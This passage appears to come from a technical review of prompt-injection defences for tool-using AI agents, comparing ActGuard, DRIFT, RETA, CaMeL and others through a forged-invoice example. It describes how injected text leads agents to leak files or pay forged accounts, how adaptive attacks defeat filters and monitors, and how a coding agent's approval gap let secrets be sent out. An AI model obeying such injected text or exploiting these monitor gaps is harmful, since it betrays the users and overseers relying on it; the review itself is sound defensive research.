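ActGuard combines security and utility far better than DRIFT here, and its result with GPT-4o-mini is excellent. It had less room to improve security with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most capable of the three agents, because attacks rarely succeeded even without a defense. With ActGuard, that agent also completed six fewer of the 60 tasks, a drop of ten percentage points.

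The Gemini results are odd, because a defence shouldn't make an agent complete five times as many tasks when nobody is attacking it. Li and colleagues measured 30% for the same model without a defence, so the 5% baseline may be too low. ActGuard also gives the agent new instructions, including to continue until the task is complete and not to follow unrelated orders in outside text. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than from inspecting calls. Wang and colleagues tested versions of ActGuard with parts removed, but none that kept only the instructions.

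The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 47.5% of the attacked tasks when GPT-5-mini was the verifier, but only 24.0% when GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier. Both verifiers found more than 97% of the injected passages, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, also flagged far more harmless text, and masking that text removed information the agent needed.

ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds. DRIFT took 237 seconds.

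### Is predicting one step better than planning them all?

Wang and colleagues support their design by comparing predicting one step ahead with planning the whole task. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, they report 65.89% for predicting one step ahead and 10.17% for planning the whole task. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that predicting one step ahead is much better.

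The predicted set, which can contain three tools, included the next tool at 65.89% of steps, while 10.17% of runs matched a plan for the entire task. Wang and colleagues give no formula for either measure, but matching a whole run is much harder than including the next tool at a single step.

If each one-step prediction had an independent 65.89% chance of being right, all the predictions in a seven-step run would be right only about 5% of the time. By this rough measure, the 10.17% for whole plans doesn't look worse. A fair test would score both methods on the same steps and allow the whole plan several possible tools per step too.

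The results support using the prediction as a reference rather than a whitelist. About a third of the tools the agent used without an attack were outside the predicted set. A defence that blocked every tool outside the set would interrupt nearly every long task. Requiring an exact match with a plan for the whole task would also fail, since about nine in ten runs without an attack departed from the plan at some point.

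Under attack, one-step coverage fell slightly, to 61.07%, while whole-plan matches fell to zero for all three models. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the agent took an extra step for the attacker, which a reference plan is supposed to reveal. Wang and colleagues treat the zero as a weakness of planning far ahead, but if a planner wrote the plan from the user's request alone, an injection could not have changed it.

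### Can the agent make a clean prediction from a contaminated history?

The agent that makes ActGuard's predictions also reads the attacker's text. Its prediction for the first step after an injection is safe, because the agent makes it before reading the text. When the agent proposes opening the invoice at step 2, it also predicts the tools for step 3. If text in the invoice then leads it to email private files at step 3, the email tool will probably be outside the predicted set.

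An attack that takes effect later is harder to catch. At step 3, the agent makes the payment and predicts step 4 with the injection already in its history. If the injected text leads it to send an email after the payment, the predicted set may already include the email tool. Only the check on the tool's arguments could then stop the call.

The small drop in coverage under attack is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If an injection corrupts both the prediction and the next call in the same way, the two will match. Without a formula for coverage, it's unclear whether such a case counts as a successful prediction.

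A better test is to remove the check on arguments. In AgentDyn's daily-life setting, this raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%, the largest increase from removing any component. Many of the attacks must have used tools in the predicted set. The injections may have influenced the predictions, or the attacker's tools may have been plausible because everyday tasks often involve sending emails and making payments. When the prediction includes the attacker's tool, it gives no protection, and ActGuard depends on tracing the arguments and on the verifier's judgement.

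If the verifier confirms an injection, the agent repeats its prediction from the cleaned history, so the damage doesn't have to last. But ActGuard searches only tool results. A malicious tool description, a stored preference or an edited plan could affect the first prediction, and ActGuard would have no passage to mask. Wang and colleagues' threat model doesn't cover those attacks.

### When revising the plan doesn't undo the damage

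In September 2026, Zang, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* that an agent that revises its plan often doesn't recover by itself, even after it finds evidence against the attacker's claims.

In the experiment, agents running on GPT-5.1 judged material from a third party, such as a résumé or a loan application, in 112 tasks. An attacker controlled that material, and the agent read it before making its first plan. Every task also had tools that could supply truthful evidence against the attacker's preferred decision. The agents revised their plans in one of four ways. One used only the tool results, and each of the others added either self-criticism, a written reflection or facts from independent sources.

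The first round of revision corrected 46% of the plans that the attacker had influenced. The second round corrected about 13% of those that remained, and the third about 7%. Roughly 44% of the influenced plans would therefore remain uncorrected after all three rounds.

The later rounds may have faced only the hardest cases, but two experiments by Zang and colleagues show that the early stages matter in themselves. They prevented the correction in one round at a time, which raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points for the first round, 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. They also varied when the attacker's text arrived, while keeping the number of later revisions the same. The attack succeeded 43.5% of the time if the text arrived before the first plan and 29.9% if it arrived after the third round.

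The agent's record of its own work seems to preserve the attacker's influence. Attack success fell from 43.5% to 30.7% when Zang and colleagues limited what the agent received in each round to the task and the previous round. It fell to 27.2% when they instead kept the full record but replaced the parts that supported the attacker with neutral text.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the agent had better evidence. The success rate was 58.8% when the tools returned no evidence against the attacker's claim and 18.3% when the agent received all the available evidence. When the agent had to find the evidence itself, the rate was 43.5%, so much of the useful information was never used in the plan.

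These attacks changed a judgement rather than triggering an unauthorised tool call, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would email private files. They are more relevant to cases where an agent accepts a false premise. Suppose the doctored invoice leads the agent to note that the supplier has changed banks. When the agent later compares the account numbers and finds a mismatch, it already has an explanation in its own notes.

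Masking the invoice at that point might not be enough, because ActGuard removes confirmed passages from tool results but leaves the agent's short explanations of its earlier calls in the history. If one of those explanations repeats the claim about the new bank, that claim can still influence the next call after the original sentence is removed. Kim and colleagues' CausalArmor also masks reasoning that an injection may have contaminated, which seems sensible.

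Zang and colleagues tried a more general remedy. After every round, a small model rewrites the history as a structured record of the completed steps, the remaining steps, the tool calls and the evidence they returned. The record leaves out the agent's reasoning and tentative conclusions. For one type of agent, this reduced the success rate of their strongest attack from 82% to 35%.

They call these results preliminary, and a 35% success rate is still high. In the invoice example, such a record could leave out the agent's remark about the new bank, making the mismatch harder to explain away. It would still include the false account number, because that number is part of the evidence a tool returned.

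## How well do the checks hold up together, and against attackers who adapt?

Most attack success rates for these defences come from static attacks, which researchers choose before the test and don't change during it. A real attacker can send a forged invoice, see whether the money arrives, and send a different one if it doesn't.

### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

Suppose a defence blocks 99 of 100 wordings of the same attack. A static test that tries each wording once gives a 1% attack success rate, but an attacker who can keep trying only has to find the one that works. Static tests also tend to reuse well-known attack texts, which a developer may have used to build the defence.

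In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences of four kinds on AgentDojo and recorded the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack against each. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the best adaptive attacks 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones.

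The two kinds of test used different cases, which makes the comparison less clean. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive ones ran on only 40, which He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The averages over all the attacks, rather than just the best ones, help to show how much this matters:

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Kind | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
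|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Sandwiching | Prompting | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Filtering | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 3.5% | 12.5% |

PIGuard blocked nearly every static attack but almost no adaptive ones. The choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the drop, because the undefended agent did about equally well in both tests. Sandwiching, which just repeats the user's request, roughly halved attack success in both. It did much worse than PIGuard against static attacks but much better against adaptive ones, so a developer who compares defences only on static attacks can pick the wrong one.

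RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to reason before each call about whether the call follows from the user's request. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, and the most effective one succeeded 7.5% of the time. In some of the remaining failures, the model identified an instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use outside data that the task needed, which would hinder tasks such as paying invoices.

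Training against an automated attacker doesn't guarantee this kind of resistance. In a pilot experiment, the attacker kept finding variations of the same few attacks. The model learned to resist those, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore also rewards its training attacker for variety.

Adaptive results depend on how hard the attacker tries. In the AttriGuard tests, an attacker with up to 200 attempts per case beat MELON 82% of the time, far more often than here. Any success rate measured for adaptive attacks is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that attacks in a 2025 study bypassed twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

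He et al. didn't test CaMeL or IPIGuard because they considered current benchmarks unfair to designs with a fixed plan, which makes some of the attacks irrelevant and some of the user's tasks impossible. Even defences that enforce fixed rules can have gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands, of which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of what an agent may do, such as saved payees, is safer because anything its author forgot stays blocked.

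### What a proof can establish

A test can't show that no attack works, no matter how many attacks it includes. A proof could, but it needs a precise definition of security. The obvious definition, that nothing an outsider receives from the agent depends on the user's private data, is too strict. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability would fail it, even though the user wants the assistant to do that.

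Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both have the same plan and the same monitor (the software that allows or blocks each call), but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

More formally, take two runs r₁ and r₂ in which the user has different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. The runs leak the difference if the attacker does the same thing in both but observes different results:

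Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

For every such leak in the real agent, the reference agent must have two runs that leak the difference between the same secrets, though the attacker may have to send the reference agent a different text. If an injection makes the meeting assistant send the user's calendar, that isn't a new leak, because a genuine meeting request would have made it send the same calendar. If the injection also makes it send a password reset code, the agent fails the test.

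Suppose an agent's job includes telling people whether they have guessed a secret number correctly, and an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The basic definition still accepts this, because it allows a different text for each pair of secrets, and for any two numbers there is a guess whose answer would have told them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects it.

The main result is the fence theorem. If the monitor takes away every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem also satisfies the stricter definition. Dongol proved or refuted security for 25 small example agents, including these:

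| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent gives up its sending tool before reading an email | Secure |
| It gives up the tool just after reading the email | Can leak private data already in memory |
| The user approves the next use of the sending tool | Leaks, because an injection can use up the approval on another message |
| The user approves one exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can observe the timing |
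| Markers label the email as untrusted | Leaks if the model ignores the markers |

Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of this in about 31,600 lines. That makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but Isabelle can't check whether the definitions match a real agent. The theorems rely on seven assumptions about the system around the model:

1. Trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
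2. Every tool call goes through the monitor.
3. Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the agent to read it.
4. The attacker can't see when the monitor refuses a call.
5. The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
6. A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text.
7. The attacker can't write to sources that the system trusts.

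An agent with the kind of memory that MemoryDojo tests would violate the sixth assumption, and one that trusts a calendar open to outside invitations would violate the seventh. The fence theorem also assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that neither a secret nor the monitor's response affects when the model obeys the injection. The theory doesn't cover agents that choose every step as they go, because they have no fixed plan.

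In the doctored invoice example, a fence could stop case (a), the theft of private files, by removing the email tool before the agent opens the message. But the agent must keep the payment tool because it has to make a transfer after reading the invoice. If an injection could call that tool and put private data in the payment note, the theorem would no longer apply, and the monitor would need another rule, such as requiring approval of the exact payment.

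Case (b), the false account number, is outside the theory because Dongol considers only leaks. The reference agent would also read the forged number and pay that account, so an agent could be relatively secure and still pay every forged invoice it receives.

Relative security can also fail when tools are combined. One of Dongol's agents is secure with only an inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but leaks with both, so a developer who adds a tool needs a new proof. A monitor that refuses every call is secure by this definition, so somebody still has to measure utility separately.

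### What lies outside a proof about tool calls

Some harm never passes through a tool call. The agent can give the user false information in a summary, as in the 23 attacks on ROPE that succeeded through the agent's reply. False information can also weaken a later check. If the agent tells the user that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details, the user is more likely to approve the payment.

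Data can also leak through calls that the rules permit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but mistakenly exempted a common network command. An injection used that command to send secrets from the developer's machine. The monitor worked as designed, but its policy was wrong, and a proof that software enforces its policy would not reveal that kind of error.

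#### When something changes after the check

A correct check can also be out of date by the time the call runs, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An agent might verify the account number in a shared supplier file, spend a few seconds deciding on its next step, and then pay whichever account the file lists by then, even if someone has changed it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as though it hasn't changed. Combining the two calls into one operation reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in their Slack tests. All their measures together lowered the share of runs with this problem only from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to interpret because their hand labelling found the problem in 55 of the 66 plans.

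Web pages change even more often. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket for at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change: the page's layout, its data, or a time limit such as the expiry of a one-time code. Agents that select page elements instead of screen positions often coped with layout changes, but no design prevented the other two kinds of failure.

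Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the agent is deciding, then checking the record just before the agent acts. If the software finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and tells the user. This reduces the time in which a change can go undetected from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It could also cancel many harmless actions on a page that updates constantly.

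The fix is simpler for payments. The check should cover the exact account number and amount, and the software should send those same values to the bank without looking them up again. If the agent relied on a balance or a due date, it should reread that value immediately before paying.

Rashidi considers this part of a wider problem, in which a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. Other examples are tool descriptions that change after installation and a Claude Code flaw, since patched, that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

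### Putting the checks in order

No single check covers everything the invoice agent needs, but several can work in sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, giving it only the permissions the task needs, and sending every action through a monitor that it can't bypass. Dongol's results add that limits on tools should be in place before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the invoice, a reasonable order would be:

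| Step | What happens | What it stops | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | A model writes the plan from the request, using tool descriptions that haven't changed since approval | Calls to tools the task doesn't need | A short list of tools, and a plan that compares the account number with the last payment |
| 2. Parse | A model without tools extracts the payment details | Most instructions in the invoice | The amount, account number and due date, labelled as untrusted |
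| 3. Apply rules | Software checks each call against the plan, the saved payees and a spending limit | A second transfer, or payment before the comparison | Routine payments go to step 6, unplanned steps to step 4, and new accounts to step 5 |
| 4. Review | A model that hasn't read the invoice judges unplanned steps | Steps that don't serve the request | Useful steps, such as finding the bank's one-time code |
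| 5. Ask | The user sees the account number, its source and the number used last time | A false account, if the user calls the supplier | Approval for one payee and one amount |
| 6. Check again | Software compares the final call with the version that passed | Details that have changed since | The payment |

In case (a), the attack ends at step 1 because the agent never gets a tool for sending email. In case (b), the false number passes through the plan and the parser, but the rules send it to the user because it doesn't match the saved one. A genuine invoice from a new supplier also goes to the user. The user should be able to open the original invoice at step 5, since the parser may have removed a suspicious explanation.

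Nobody has tested this proposed order as a whole, and there is little evidence on how such layers work together. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolating agents from the rest of a computer and six on controlling their permissions. None of the papers compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

The closest result in Rashidi's survey is for Agent-Sentry (a different system from AgentSentry). It first compares the agent's sequence of actions with legitimate past runs, then applies fixed rules to sensitive values, and uses a language model only for ambiguous cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded, which is encouraging, but it blocked 4.9% of harmless runs. A company would also need a record of past runs to compare new ones with.

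### How the errors add up

The calculations here are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a check wrongly blocks a share f of honest calls, and its errors are independent. The chance that it blocks at least one call in a task of n calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

PlanGuard's overall false-positive rate is 1.49%. If errors were independent across calls, a task of 20 calls would have about a 26% chance of at least one false block. If the errors all fell on the same few tasks, only about 1.5% of tasks would be affected. The real share is probably in between, since a check that gets one call in a task wrong may get others wrong too.

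Now suppose there are two checks. Each misses 10% of malicious calls and wrongly blocks 1.49% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. The result depends on how the developer combines them:

| Arrangement | Malicious calls missed | Honest 20-call tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 26% |
| Both must approve a call | 1% | 45% |
| The second can overrule a block by the first | 19% | 0.4% |

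Requiring both checks to approve an action is much safer but stops nearly half of the long tasks. Letting the second check overrule the first almost eliminates false blocks, but an attacker then has to fool only one of them. A sensible compromise is to require both approvals for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and to let the second check overrule a block on actions like an extra inbox search.

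As with a planner and its reviewer, the combined miss rate rises from 1% towards 10% if the two checks make the same mistakes. An attacker who adapts makes this worse by looking for attacks that pass both. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A saved list of payees and a model's judgement are likely to fail for different reasons, so they work better together than two models reading the same invoice. A third or fourth check with no outside record of the real account number would add false alarms and very little security against a forged one.

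### What the checks cost

The table combines results from six papers. They measured overhead with different models and tasks, so small differences mean little. Times are multiples of an undefended agent's time, and a range means that results differed between studies or models.

| Defence | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| MELON | 1.5 to 2 times | – |
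| ToolFence | 1.6 times | – |
| AgentSentry | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 times | – |
| IPIGuard | 4 to 9 times | 2.2 times |
| DRIFT | 4 to 7 times | 1.0 times |
| CaMeL | 4 to 15 times | 3.3 times |

The times for MELON and IPIGuard come from the AttriGuard tests by He and colleagues, as does CaMeL's highest figure. CaMeL's lowest, 212 seconds per task, comes from the ActGuard tests by Wang and colleagues. *AgentSentry* gives its own figures for tasks without an attack. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) introduces Tool-Guard, a defence against poisoned tool descriptions, and compares its speed with that of Progent and DRIFT.

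*ToolFence* (2026) shows how a defence can save time by using a model only when necessary. If a call matches the expected plan and its arguments match the expected values, ordinary software approves it. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, compared with 81.7 seconds for CaMeL. This supports applying fixed rules before a reviewer, the order used for the invoice agent.

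Most of the token figures come from *CapLite* (2026), which tested defences on 15 small models. The undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task and CaMeL used 93,700. The paper's own defence, CapLite, used 17,100 and let no attacks through, but it completed about 29% of attacked tasks. Progent completed 40.6% but let 676 attacks through.

A low token count can simply mean that a defence ended tasks early. In the ActGuard tests, tool filtering cut token use by about 95%, but the agent completed only 5.4% of attacked tasks. Tokens per completed task is a fairer measure. Calculating it from the figures in *CapLite* gives roughly 59,000 tokens for CapLite, 81,000 for DRIFT, 156,000 for Progent and 345,000 for CaMeL.

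A total token count can also understate how much a defense adds to the cost. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to 17 computer-use tasks. Input tokens rose by 64%, but output tokens, which model providers usually charge more for, rose about 35-fold. The evaluation gave the defended agent five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

Installing a defence also takes work. In the *Landscape* survey, Wang and colleagues found that 22 of 41 defences run as add-ons outside the agent's loop. Eight require a different prompt structure, and four require replacing the agent's model, which may be impossible for a company that rents its model from a provider.

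These figures exclude the time people spend answering approval requests. For a supplier payment, CaMeL's extra minute or two hardly matters compared with the time it takes to confirm a new account number by phone, but it could make a live-chat assistant for customers unusable.
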